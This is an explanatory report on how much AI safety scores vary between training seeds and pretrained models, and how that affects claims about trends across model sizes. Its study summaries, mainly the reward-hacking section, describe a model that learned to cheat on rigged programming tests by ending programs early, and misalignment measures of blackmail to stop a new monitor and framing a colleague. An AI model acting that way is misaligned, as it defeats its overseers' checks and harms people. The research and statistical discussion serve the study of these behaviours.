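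Fraser and colleagues used supervised training, and reasoning RL may affect refusals differently. In another experiment, they trained the 1B model on its own answers to the same questions instead of answers written by people, and harmfulness rose much less. Reasoning RL also trains a model on its own answers, so it may disturb refusals less than ordinary supervised training. But RL selects among those answers by reward and often continues for thousands of steps, which this experiment did not imitate.

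In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) used supervised training to make Qwen3-8B refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. They trained it on each of three data mixtures with the same two seeds and compared the resulting models after each of 12 passes through the data. The two seeds differed by at most 8.0 percentage points in over-refusal (the share of harmless requests refused) and 2.3 points in the average share of unsafe responses on three harmful test sets.

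The over-refusal test has only 250 harmless prompts, so an 8-point gap is a difference of 20 prompts. One of the mixtures reached a refusal rate near 70%. At that rate, sampling alone could give the difference between two models a standard deviation of up to 4.1 points. The 8-point gap was also the largest of 35 comparisons, so it is weak evidence that the training seed had an effect.

A better test is the group's set of 6,000 requests for political manipulation. At the end of training, the refusal rates of the two seeds differed by 4.1 points for one mixture, 1.6 for another and 0.3 for the third. Sampling noise in these differences has a standard deviation of at most about 0.8 points, so the training seed almost certainly caused most of the 4.1-point gap. The model was trained to refuse this kind of request, so training a behavior directly doesn't guarantee that it will be stable between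 seeds. López-Ávila and colleagues caution that two seeds are too few for a robust estimate of variance.

Two other studies suggest moderate spreads. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Llama and Mistral models on a series of tasks and measured how often attacks on them succeeded. The success rate's standard deviation across three seeds was 0.5 to 2.5 points. After ordinary training without safety measures, attacks succeeded 75.3 ± 1.3% of the time on the Mistral model and 41.0 ± 2.5% on the Llama model. Chang and colleagues studied 150 models with 1B parameters and attributed 19% of the variance in non-refusal rates to the seed used in supervised and preference training.

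### RL runs that report a safety score

Some safety scores vary very little between seeds after RL. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, trained a 4B model to monitor AI agents. Before each action, the monitor decides whether to let the agent continue, to ask for clarification or to stop it. Across three training seeds, the monitor failed to intervene in time in 28.0% of harmful cases, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The standard deviation of its overall accuracy was 0.5 points.

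This is evidence that safety scores aren't always noisy, but it doesn't contradict the hypothesis about refusals. The reward in StepSafe directly scores the monitor's safety decisions. The group also chose the best checkpoint of each run on a separate validation set, which may have reduced the spread. With only three runs, the 95% interval for the 0.6-point standard deviation is 0.3 to 3.8 points. The group trained an 8B monitor as well, but its table of seed results covers only the 4B model.

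Work on reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the task, tests the hypothesis more closely. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) used GRPO to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect automatic tests, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran, and the prompt included hints on how to cheat.

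After training, the researchers measured whether the model also behaved badly in other situations. Their misalignment score averages ten measures from 0 to 1, including how often the model tries to stop a new monitoring system by means such as blackmail and how often it frames a colleague for breaking the law. The training reward did not cover any of this behavior.

Five runs used the standard conditions. Those that learned to cheat did so in nearly 100% of their attempts by the end, yet their misalignment scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. In another condition, with four runs, the model had first trained on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The runs that learned to cheat in this condition also ended up cheating almost all the time, and their misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. The standard deviations were roughly 5 and 9 percentage points,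 respectively.

The runs agree on the rewarded behavior and differ on behavior outside the reward, as the hypothesis predicts. But evaluation noise explains some of the differences. Unlike ordinary reasoning RL, these runs also deliberately rewarded cheating and usually lasted only 24 steps, with four problems per step. Misalignment rose sharply during training, and a quickly changing score may vary more between runs than a stable one.

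The table collects these results. All standard deviations are in percentage points and include some evaluation noise. Those for Fraser and colleagues and for Jose and Stastny are estimates from the published ranges.

| Study | Training | Model | Training seeds | Safety score | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser and colleagues | Supervised | Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | Unsafe requests fulfilled | 3.9 in the widest case |
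| López-Ávila and colleagues | Supervised | Qwen3-8B | 2 | Political manipulation refused | 0.2 to 2.9 |
| *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* | A series of tasks | Llama and Mistral | 3 | Successful attacks | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Gu and colleagues | RL that rewards safety decisions | Qwen3-4B | 3 | Harmful cases missed | 0.6 |
| Jose and Stastny | RL that rewards cheating | Llama-3.3-70B | 4 or 5 | Misalignment | About 5 and 9 |

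Some of Jose and Stastny's runs never learned to cheat, and misalignment did not rise in those runs. Such all-or-nothing outcomes are a particular problem when each model size gets only one run, because a researcher could easily mistake chance for a size threshold. If half of all runs discovered the exploit regardless of size, six single runs would split cleanly by size, with cheating only above or only below some point, about 16% of the time.

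*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) tests the hypothesis on a smaller scale in ordinary programming tasks, repeating reasoning RL with three seeds at both 7B and 32B. At 32B, the share of problems solved had a standard deviation below 0.5 points. With one of the recipes, the share of answers that failed by exceeding resource limits, such as a time limit, had a standard deviation of 1.3 points. If slow and incorrect programs both earn no reward, training does not favor one kind of failure over the other, which could explain the larger spread. Three runs are too few to be confident of the difference.

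The same study provides the best hint so far that seed-to-seed variation may shrink with model size. The standard deviation of the share of problems solved was about 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7B and less than 0.5 at 32B. But these are programming scores, and refusals may not follow the same pattern.

Other RL studies cover parts of the question. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied reward hacking with ten seeds per condition, in experiments small enough to run without a GPU. *SimHack* (2026) tried to predict when reward hacking would begin after a change in model size or prompt order, which the training seed often controls. On LeetCode programming problems, *Countdown-Code* (2026) found reward hacking rates of 14% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 10% for two other models with 7B or 8B parameters. If these rates vary between seeds as much as some of the scores in the table, the 4-point difference between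 models could be due to chance.

A literature search found no study that repeated reasoning RL with several training seeds at several model sizes and reported refusals, deception, reward hacking or misalignment for each run. Researchers therefore don't know how much refusal rates vary between seeds after ordinary mathematics training, or whether they vary more for a 0.5B model than for a 32B model. A team that wants to interpret a trend in refusals across model sizes has to measure the variation between seeds in its own runs.

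## Why repeating the training run does not repeat the model size

If the team in the invented ladder trained each of its six models 20 times, it would know the average refusal rate at each rung quite precisely. It would still have only six pretrained models, each with its own base-model effect, which extra runs cannot remove. The reasoning has five steps:

1. A claim that refusals rise with size concerns models of each size in general, including models that nobody has trained yet.
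2. A ladder usually has one pretrained model per size.
3. Pretrained models of the same size differ by chance, even when a team makes them from the same data with the same settings.
4. Every RL run at a rung starts from the same pretrained model and inherits its peculiarities.
5. More RL runs therefore cannot average those peculiarities out.

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, has its own random seed, which sets the starting values of the parameters and the order of the documents. There is only one good measurement of how much models pretrained with different seeds differ in safety, and it was made at 1B parameters.

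### Adding up the three deviations

Let $y_{srk}$ be the score at rung $s$ from RL run $r$ and test $k$. A simple model of it is

$$y_{srk} = \alpha + \beta \log_2 N_s + b_s + t_{sr} + e_{srk}$$

Here $N_s$ is the number of parameters, $\alpha$ sets the overall level, and $\beta$ is the change in score per doubling of size. The base-model effect $b_s$ has standard deviation $\tau$ across pretrained models of the same size. The deviation of a single training run, $t_{sr}$, has standard deviation $\sigma_t$, and the evaluation noise, $e_{srk}$, has standard deviation $\sigma_e$.

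Suppose the team trains $R$ runs at a rung and tests each $K$ times. Averaging the $K$ tests of one run reduces the evaluation variance to $\sigma_e^2/K$. Averaging the $R$ runs divides this by $R$ and reduces the training-run variance to $\sigma_t^2/R$, because each run has its own independent deviation. But $b_s$ is the same number in all $RK$ scores, so their average contains it in full. The variance of the rung's mean is

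$$\text{Var}(\bar y_s) = \tau^2 + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{RK}$$

As $R$ grows, the last two terms shrink toward zero and $\tau^2$ stays.

The table below shows the effect on the standard error of one rung's mean, in percentage points. The figures are for one test per run, with $\sigma_e$ = 1.8 points as in the invented 300-request test. $\sigma_t$ = 2.1 and $\tau$ = 2.7 come from the experiment by Chang and colleagues described below.

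| RL runs at the rung | No base-model effect | Base-model effect of 2.7 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.7 |

Twenty runs could therefore agree closely and all be several points away from what is typical of 7B models.

### Counting runs as if they were models

Suppose someone tests whether heavier cars use more fuel by recording 50 trips in one light car and 50 in one heavy car. The heavy car has a sticking brake, which raises its fuel use on every trip. The 50 trips measure that car's fuel use accurately, but the comparison still includes only one heavy car. Treating the trips as 50 heavy cars would make the brake fault look like an effect of weight.

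Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. *How experimental biology and ecology can support evidence-based decision-making in conservation* gives the example of two fish tanks, one treated and one control, with 100 fish measured in each. Any difference between the tanks, such as their distance from the laboratory door, affects all the fish inside. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found the mistake in 12% of the papers in one issue of a leading journal and suspected it in another 36%.

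To count replicates correctly, a researcher has to identify the experimental unit, which *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines as the smallest entity that can independently receive a treatment. In a comparison of model sizes, the treatment is the parameter count, which is set before pretraining, so the unit is the pretrained model rather than the RL run. The same runs can be replicates for a different question. If a team compares two RL recipes on one 7B model, each run can receive either recipe, so five runs of each recipe are five independent units per recipe, although the result applies only to that 7B model.

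This mistake can produce false trends. Suppose size has no effect on refusals, $\tau$ is 2.7 points, $\sigma_t$ is 2.1, and the team trains five runs at each of the six sizes in the invented ladder. If it fits a line to the 30 scores as though they were independent, it will find a trend significant at the 5% level about a third of the time. With 20 runs per size, this happens more than 60% of the time, because the extra runs shrink the calculated error much more than the real one.

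The remedy is to average the runs at each size and fit the line to the six averages. The scatter of these averages around the line includes the base-model effect, so the false-alarm rate returns to 5% if the true trend is straight and the spread is the same at every size. However, six points give only a rough estimate of the scatter.

In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem when comparing five sizes of BERT, an early language model. They pretrained each size with ten seeds, then trained every resulting model five times on a language task. When they treated the 50 runs at each size as independent, they estimated that the largest model did worse than the smallest on at least 6% of the test questions. When they combined the five runs from each pretrained model, leaving ten independent units per size, the estimate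 fell to about 4%.

### A measurement with 150 models

Chang and colleagues separated the effect of the base model from the effect of later training. Their base models came from *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), a collection of models pretrained on 25 data recipes, each a particular choice of text sources, filtering and mixing. For each recipe, they took three 1B models that differed only in their pretraining seed. They gave each model the same safety training twice, with two post-training seeds, which produced 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models.

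Every model then answered 3,212 harmful requests 20 times each, all in wordings meant to get around a refusal. A judge model labeled the answers, and the score was the average share that were not refusals. After a correction for judge errors, the variance of this score across models divided as follows:

| Source | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
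| Base model within a recipe | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

A team that repeats only post-training keeps the same recipe and base model. The post-training seed accounts for 19 / (32 + 19), or about 37%, of the variance within a recipe. Averaging over unlimited post-training seeds would remove only that share and leave the other 63%. Unlimited runs from one base model therefore reduce the variance only as much as about 1.6 runs that each start from a different base model.

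The standard deviations were 2.7 percentage points for the base model and 2.1 for the post-training seed. Chang and colleagues used these to calculate the standard error of a recipe's average score for several designs.

| Base models | One seed each | Two seeds each | Four seeds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

Two base models with one seed each give a smaller error than one base model with four seeds, though the intervals overlap. Reducing the error to 1 point would take 12 base models with one seed each. With fewer than eight base models, no number of seeds would be enough.

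The intervals are too wide to establish that the base model matters more than the post-training seed on these prompts. The difference between the two variances is 3.1 squared points, with an interval from −0.6 to 6.9. The next table shows that the shares also change with the test and the judge. Its rates are not corrected for judge errors, so its first row differs slightly from the figures above.

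| Test prompts and judge | Data recipe | Base model | Post-training seed | Within-recipe variance that unlimited seeds would remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful requests, main judge | 51% | 31% | 18% | 37% |
| Disguised harmful requests, second judge | 23% | 49% | 28% | 36% |
| Plain harmful requests, main judge | 62% | 29% | 9% | 24% |
| Harmless requests, main judge | 12% | 72% | 16% | 18% |

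The base model had the larger share in all four cases. For harmless requests, the interval for the difference in variance excludes zero. The data recipe's share is much less certain, partly because of one outlying recipe. Its models failed to refuse about 66% of the time by the main judge's labels, compared with an average of 53%. Without that recipe, the share in the first row would fall from 51% to roughly 30%.

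Comparing models prompt by prompt shows more clearly how much a trained model inherits from its base model. Chang and colleagues correlated the per-prompt non-refusal rates of pairs of models and corrected for sampling noise. The average correlation was 0.984 for two models from the same base model. It was 0.811 for two models from different base models of the same recipe, hardly more than the 0.779 for models from different recipes.

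Reusing the pretraining seed does not reproduce the base-model effect either. The group pretrained one 1B model twice more from its original seed. Rounding differences made the new runs diverge at the first step, and after safety training the correlation across the three runs was only 0.844, so a base-model effect is specific to one pretraining run.

### What may differ in reasoning RL

Chang and colleagues put the 150 models through supervised training and then preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. They left out the RL stages of the procedure they followed. Their post-training seed set only the order of the examples, whereas the seed in reasoning RL also affects the sampled answers. RL runs from one base model might therefore vary more, in which case repeating them would remove more than 37% of the variance.

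Another difference works in the opposite direction. Many teams start reasoning RL from a released chat model, which has already had safety training with one seed. Every RL run then shares the random effects of that stage as well as those of pretraining. If RL preserves these differences, $\tau$ would combine both sources and come to about 3.4 points instead of 2.7.

RL may not preserve what a model inherits from its base model. When Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples in the supervised stage, the correlation between models trained from the same base model before and after the change was only 0.558. What a model inherits depends on the training that follows, so a value of $\tau$ from one recipe is only a rough guide to its value under another.

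The judge also missed many refusals. Its average non-refusal rate was 52.8%, which fell to 27.8% after correction with human labels. The standard deviations of 2.7 and 2.1 points are based on the judge's uncorrected labels, so the true ones may be about half as large, though their ratio would hardly change.

### Can a study claim less, or measure the change instead?

A team may legitimately want to describe only the six models it has. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) separates claims about an artifact, meaning one trained model, from claims about the procedure that produced it. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* makes a similar distinction for animal experiments, where repeated measurements on one mouse are not independent if the researchers want to learn about mice in general. A company choosing which of its own models to release needs only claims about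 those models, so $\tau$ drops out of the error and more RL runs do help.

The narrower claim is that this 32B model refuses more often than this 0.5B model after this training. We can't infer from it that size causes the difference, or predict how often a 70B model or next year's 32B model will refuse. Chang and colleagues' data show how easily a difference between two individual models can fail to hold for the groups they come from. When they compared one model from each of two data recipes, the result was the reverse of the ranking by six-model averages in 23.4% of cases. The rate was still 14.8% among recipes whose averages differed by at least 2 points.

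A different proposal is to report how much RL changed each model's refusal rate. Sellam and colleagues recommend a paired design of this kind, in which a researcher compares each pretrained model with a modified version of itself. Subtracting the starting score removes whatever was already unusual about a model before RL, but not any unusual response to RL. Suppose scores before and after RL each vary by 2.7 points among pretrained models, with a correlation of 0.8. The change then varies by

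$$2.7 \times \sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.8} \approx 1.7$$

points. With a correlation below 0.5, the change would vary more than the final score does. Subtraction also achieves little if the pretrained models have had no safety training and almost never refuse, because their starting scores would all be close to zero. Sellam and colleagues' design avoids these problems by repeating the comparison on many pretrained models, which a ladder with one per size can't do.

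### Whether the base-model effect shrinks with size

Larger models might differ less between pretraining runs, in which case the problem would matter mainly for the smallest models in a comparison. Zhong and colleagues' BERT models give this idea some support. Two of the smallest models disagreed on 7.2% of test questions when they shared a pretraining seed and on 10.7% when they did not. For the largest models, the figures were 8.6% and 10.1%. The extra disagreement from a new pretraining run fell from 3.5 percentage points to 1.5, while the disagreement from later training grew.

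*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) suggests the opposite. It covers ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14M to 410M parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent between runs, but the only two outliers were at 410M, the largest size. Only these two runs had sudden jumps in training error. If larger models are more likely to have such jumps, the base-model effect could grow with size, and a few extreme models would account for much of it.

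Chang and colleagues predicted that sharing a base model would matter less as size increased, and tested 12 models at each of three sizes. Sharing a base model raised the prompt-by-prompt correlation by 0.204 at 150M, 0.211 at 300M and 0.171 at 1B, which is at most a slight decline. The range of average non-refusal rates across the 12 models was 6 points at 150M, 14 at 300M and 6 at 1B. These results are weak evidence about 7B or 32B models, and nobody seems to have published the spread of refusal rates across pretraining runs at those sizes.

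The effect also depends on what the test measures. Zhong and colleagues found a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.3 points, at every size, in overall accuracy on the task the models had trained on. Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 2 points on general knowledge and reasoning tests for some 1B recipes. A small effect on mathematics scores therefore does not guarantee a small effect on refusals.

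### Using several model families

Teams can rarely afford to pretrain a 32B model again, but they can download ladders of model sizes from several developers. Suppose a team applies the same RL to four families and gives each family its own level $\alpha$ in the statistical model. Differences that affect every size in a family equally, such as a more cautious style, then do not affect the slope. Chance effects at individual sizes differ between families, so averaging the four slopes reduces them.

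Model families also differ in their training text and architecture, and developers may change the data or the safety training between a family's small and large models. Such a change distorts the trend across model sizes for reasons unrelated to parameter count, and no family-wide adjustment removes it. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, comparing two models with different recipes instead of the same recipe added a standard deviation of 3.5 points to the base model's 2.7, even though every model had the same size, architecture and safety training. Commercial families probably differ more.

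This makes agreement between families more informative than disagreement. If refusals rise with size in all four, the trend has held despite chance and differences in design. If they rise in two and fall in two, the cause could be pretraining luck, the developers' choices or a real interaction with size. Developers may also copy each other's methods, so a shared practice, such as giving larger models more safety training, could be mistaken for an effect of size in all four families.

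### Open models with repeated pretraining

A few groups have released models that let others study the base-model effect without paying for pretraining.

| Source | Sizes | Pretraining runs per size |
|---|---|---|
| Magnusson and colleagues | 14 sizes from 4M to 1B | 3 for each of 25 data recipes, but most second and third runs below 1B stop after a quarter of the training |
| van der Wal and colleagues | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M | 10 |
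| Zhong and colleagues | 5 sizes of BERT | 10 |
| Sellam and colleagues | 1 size of BERT | 25 |

For one data recipe, Chang and colleagues found three nearly full-length runs at each of 150M and 300M. Together with the 1B models, these allow a small comparison of safety across model sizes with repeated pretraining. The average non-refusal rate on disguised harmful requests fell from 78% at 150M to 70% at 300M and 49% at 1B. A base-model effect of a few points is far too small to explain a 29-point drop, so a strong trend can be visible with only three base models per size. Judge errors are a more serious concern, because people checked the labels only for answers from 1B models.

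These collections are less suitable for reasoning RL. BERT fills in missing words and does not write out solutions. The models in *DataDecide* and *PolyPythias* can generate text, but they are so small that they would probably get almost every answer wrong on the usual mathematics problems, which would leave GRPO without a learning signal. Much easier problems, such as short sums, might work.

Larger collections of models take a lot of compute. Chang and colleagues used about 745 GPU-hours to pretrain one 1B model and 30 to safety-train it. Another group pretrained ten 7B models with different seeds, at about 15,000 GPU-hours each on older processors, but has not released them. Those ten models would cover only one size in a comparison across model sizes.

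## How many runs per size a trend needs

If the score of a single run has a standard deviation of 4 points, including the noise from testing, a team that trains one run at each of the six sizes in the invented ladder has an 80% chance of detecting a trend only when the true change in refusals between the smallest and largest models is at least about 18 points. The required change falls to about 10.5 points with three runs per size and about 8 with five. If pretrained models of the same size also differ by chance, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the required change is still almost 14 points even with unlimited RL runs.

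### Comparing two sizes

In the simplest case, a team trains $n$ runs of a small model and $n$ runs of a large one and compares their average refusal rates. If the rate varies across runs with standard deviation $\sigma$ at both sizes, the difference between the averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. By convention, the difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only 5% of the time.

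A true difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass this test only half the time, since the measured difference is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. To pass 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. The probability of passing is the study's power. J-PAL, a research center that runs randomized trials on poverty, describes 5% and 80% as the typical settings and uses the term "minimum detectable effect" for the smallest effect that a study can find with them. Setting the difference $\delta$ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives

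$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs per size. Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number of runs.

| Standard deviation of one run | Runs per size for a 5-point difference | For 3 points | For 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| 3 points | 6 | 16 | 36 |
| 4 points | 11 | 28 | 63 |
| 5 points | 16 | 44 | 99 |

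The formula assumes $\sigma$ is known. A team that has to estimate it from the same runs needs one or two more per size when the table gives a number around ten. Having to estimate $\sigma$ matters much more with very few runs. At a standard deviation of 4 points, three runs per size can detect a difference of about 12 points, while two can detect only a difference of more than 20. Two or three seeds are still common in current work. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) uses two for every experiment, and *GCPO* (2026) uses three.

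Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) show in *How Many Random Seeds?* that a comparison with few seeds can find a difference that doesn't exist or miss one that does. Their examples use RL for a simulated running robot. They first compared an algorithm with itself, using five seeds for each copy, and found a significant difference (p = 0.031, meaning that chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time). They then compared two versions that did differ. With five seeds each, the difference was not significant, and they calculated a 51% chance of missing a gap as large as the one they had observed. With ten seeds each, that chance fell to 19% and the difference was significant.

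This leaves out the base-model effect. If that effect has a standard deviation of 3 points, a difference due to size would have to reach 2.8 × √2 × 3 ≈ 12 points to be detectable, no matter how many runs the team trained.

### Which standard deviation to assume

The number of runs needed is proportional to $\sigma^2$, so guessing half the true $\sigma$ gives only a quarter of the runs needed. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, uses the same formula with a standard deviation of about 5 points and gets the bottom row of the table: 16 runs for a 5-point gain, 44 for 3 points and about 99 for 2. The book is a single practitioner's account of training on one or a few GPUs, and its chapter on this calculation does not list the repeated training runs behind the 5-point figure.

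That spread may not have come from training seeds. The book's AIME 2024 results include standard deviations across four seeds of 2.9 points for a 32B model trained in a 4-bit format, 8.5 points for one trained in 16 bits, and 4.1 points for the untrained 32B model, which has no RL training seed. These look like evaluation seeds, and scores on a 30-question test can vary by up to 9.1 points from sampling alone. Verma cites a drop from 56 seeds to about 7 as a benefit of the 4-bit format, and both numbers follow from the two trained models' standard deviations if the gain is 4.5 points. The example therefore probably describes noise in testing, although Verma warns in the same chapter that only the spread between independent training runs belongs in the formula.

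Better evidence for a figure of this size comes from Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, who used supervised training to make models reason in Greek. After weeks of interpreting differences between training recipes, they trained one configuration with three different seeds. The scores on 1,000 questions were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points, and the 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had measured. They calculated that, for 90% power, they would need about 11 seeds per recipe to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm one of 3.2 points, both of which exceeded their budget.

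In the same three runs, the share of answers that lacked the requested final line varied far more, at 10%, 41% and 3%, but all three models reasoned almost entirely in Greek. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that the standard deviation across three GRPO runs of a 4B model was 0.2 points for the average over several mathematics tests and 5.1 points for AIME. By the formula, detecting a 2-point difference takes one run per size for the average and about 100 for AIME.

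A small pilot study gives only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and therefore of the number of runs needed. For the five invented runs of the 7B model, the standard deviation's 95% confidence interval is 1.6 to 7.9 points, which implies anywhere from 2 to 40 runs per size to detect a 5-point difference. Colas and colleagues give a similar example, in which an unlucky five-run pilot leads a team to plan for 7 seeds when it needs 17. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs and a final number above the calculated one. Few teams would have the compute to do that for reasoning RL. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), unlike most papers, states a minimum detectable effect, about 3 points, but it estimates the run-to-run variance from two control seeds. With two runs, the 95% interval for a standard deviation extends from less than half the measured value to about 32 times that value.

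The calculations below use a spread of 4 points for one run, close to the 4.4 points from Kirouane and Petrocheilos and to the widest spread in harmfulness that Fraser and colleagues found, 3.9 points. Several other safety scores varied less, so 4 points is cautious. The calculations use 3 points for the base-model effect, slightly more than the 2.7 that Chang and colleagues measured at 1B. Halving both values would halve every detectable change below.

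### The slope of a six-size ladder

A ladder uses all its sizes at once by fitting a straight line to the score against the logarithm of size. Let $x_s$ be the base-2 logarithm of the parameter count at size $s$, in billions, so that an increase of 1 means a doubling. The slope of the line then has a standard error of

$$\text{SE}(\hat\beta) = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the average score at one size}}{\sqrt{S_{xx}}}, \qquad S_{xx} = \sum_s (x_s - \bar x)^2$$

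Dupont and Plummer (1998), in *Power and sample size calculations for studies involving linear regression*, describe how to calculate power for a slope in clinical trials. Software such as Stata's *power oneslope* command automates the calculation. $S_{xx}$ measures how widely the model sizes are spread.

| Parameters | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_s$ | −1.00 | 0.58 | 1.58 | 2.81 | 3.81 | 5.00 |
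| Distance from the mean of 2.13 | −3.13 | −1.55 | −0.55 | 0.68 | 1.68 | 2.87 |
| Squared distance | 9.80 | 2.39 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 2.81 | 8.23 |

The squared distances sum to 24.0, and three quarters of that comes from the smallest and largest models, which also have the most influence on the result. If the 0.5B score is 5 points too low, the estimated change across the ladder rises by 3.9 points, while the same error at 3B adds only 0.7. The next section covers whether the team should therefore train more runs at some sizes than at others.

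With one run per size, the calculation has three steps:

1. The standard error of the slope is 4 / √24 ≈ 0.82 points per doubling.
2. For 80% power, the true slope has to be 2.8 times as large, or 2.3 points per doubling.
3. There are six doublings from 0.5B to 32B, so the detectable change from end to end is about 13.7 points.

If each size has $R$ runs and the base-model effect has standard deviation $\tau$, the 4 points in the first step become $\sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/R}$ under the variance model from the previous section. With three runs per size, $\tau = 3$ points and $\sigma = 4$ points, this is $\sqrt{9 + 16/3} \approx 3.8$ points, and the detectable change is 13.0 points.

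These figures are still too optimistic, because the multiplier of 2.8 assumes that the team knows the noise exactly. If the team estimates the noise from the scatter of the six averages around the line, it has only four degrees of freedom, because fitting the line's level and slope uses up two. The threshold for significance then rises from 1.96 to 2.78 standard errors, and the extra margin for 80% power rises from 0.84 to 0.94, which makes the multiplier about 3.7. The table shows the smallest detectable change from 0.5B to 32B, in percentage points, with both multipliers.

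| Runs per size | No base-model effect, noise known (2.8) | No base-model effect, noise estimated (3.7) | Base-model effect of 3 points, noise known (2.8) | Base-model effect of 3 points, noise estimated (3.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.7 | 18.2 | 17.1 | 22.8 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 10.5 | 13.0 | 17.2 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 8.1 | 12.0 | 15.9 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 5.8 | 11.2 | 14.8 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 10.3 | 13.7 |

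The last column is the realistic one for a claim about size in general. Going from one run per size to three lowers the detectable change by 5.6 points, but going from three to ten lowers it by only 2.4, and more runs on the same six base models cannot bring it below 13.7. A team describing only its own six models can leave out the base-model effect and estimate the noise from the repeated runs at each size. With three runs per size, this gives 12 degrees of freedom and a detectable change of about 8.6 points.

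Below these thresholds, a study can still detect a trend, but not reliably. If refusals truly rise by 8 points across the ladder, a study with one run per size and no base-model effect finds a significant trend only 24% of the time. Significant estimates also tend to be too large. Even a team that knows the noise exactly would need an estimated rise of at least 9.6 points to call it significant, so every significant result would overstate the true rise of 8 points.

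*Sample Size Calculations in Simple Linear Regression* (2019) names unknown variances as the main difficulty in planning sample sizes, and the invented ladder shows that they also matter when analyzing the results. The fitted line rises by 7.8 points from 0.5B to 32B, and the six scores lie within about a point of it, so the usual test gives p = 0.004. But the five runs of the 7B model had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Combined with a base-model effect of 3 points, this gives about 4 points of noise at each size. The rise is then only 1.6 standard errors, with a 95% interval from −2 to 17.5 points. If the noise were 4 points, only about 1% of ladders would lie this close to a line. The assumed noise may therefore be too high, or someone may have picked this ladder from several because it looked tidy. Repeated runs at more sizes would help settle which figure to use for training noise.

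In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommend reporting such intervals instead of calling a result "significant" or "not significant". An interval from −2 to 17.5 shows that the data are compatible with no change but also with a rise twice as large as the one observed. A report of "no significant trend" would hide the second possibility.

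Agarwal and colleagues calculate their intervals with the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing runs to imitate repetitions of the study. In their tests on Atari games, the intervals were too narrow with three runs and good with about ten or more. Colas and colleagues advise against the bootstrap below 20 runs. The two recommendations differ partly because Agarwal and colleagues combine runs from 26 games, which gives the bootstrap more data. A single safety score doesn't provide that extra data, so an interval based on the t-distribution, the source of the 2.78 above, is safer for a ladder.

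### When the scores are in perfect order

Some readers will find a ladder convincing because every model scores higher than the next smaller one. If size has no effect and the noise is the same everywhere, all 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 possible orders of six scores are equally likely, so a steady rise has a probability of 1 in 720, or 0.14%. That figure applies only if the team predicted a rise in advance. If a steady fall would have impressed the team just as much, the probability of one or the other is 1 in 360.

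The test also works for ladders that are nearly in order. In the invented ladder, only the 3B and 7B models are reversed. Six of the 720 possible orders have at most one neighboring pair reversed, so the probability of getting an order at least this close to a rise predicted in advance is 0.8% by chance. It would be 2.8% with two pairs of models reversed and 6.8% with three.

A perfect order across model sizes is good evidence against pure chance, including chance differences between pretrained models, because chance affects each model independently. It doesn't show how large the trend is, since refusal rates of 73.0, 73.1, 73.2, 73.3, 73.4 and 73.5% are also in perfect order. It also can't separate the effect of parameter count from that of anything else that changes steadily with model size, such as judge errors or the amount of safety training.

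The probability of a perfect order depends heavily on the assumption that noise is equal across sizes. Unusually noisy scores tend to land at the top or bottom of a ranking. If the noise at 0.5B and 32B were far greater than at the sizes in between, those two models would land at the correct ends a quarter of the time, and the other four would be in order 1 time in 24. The probability of a perfect order would then be 1 in 96.

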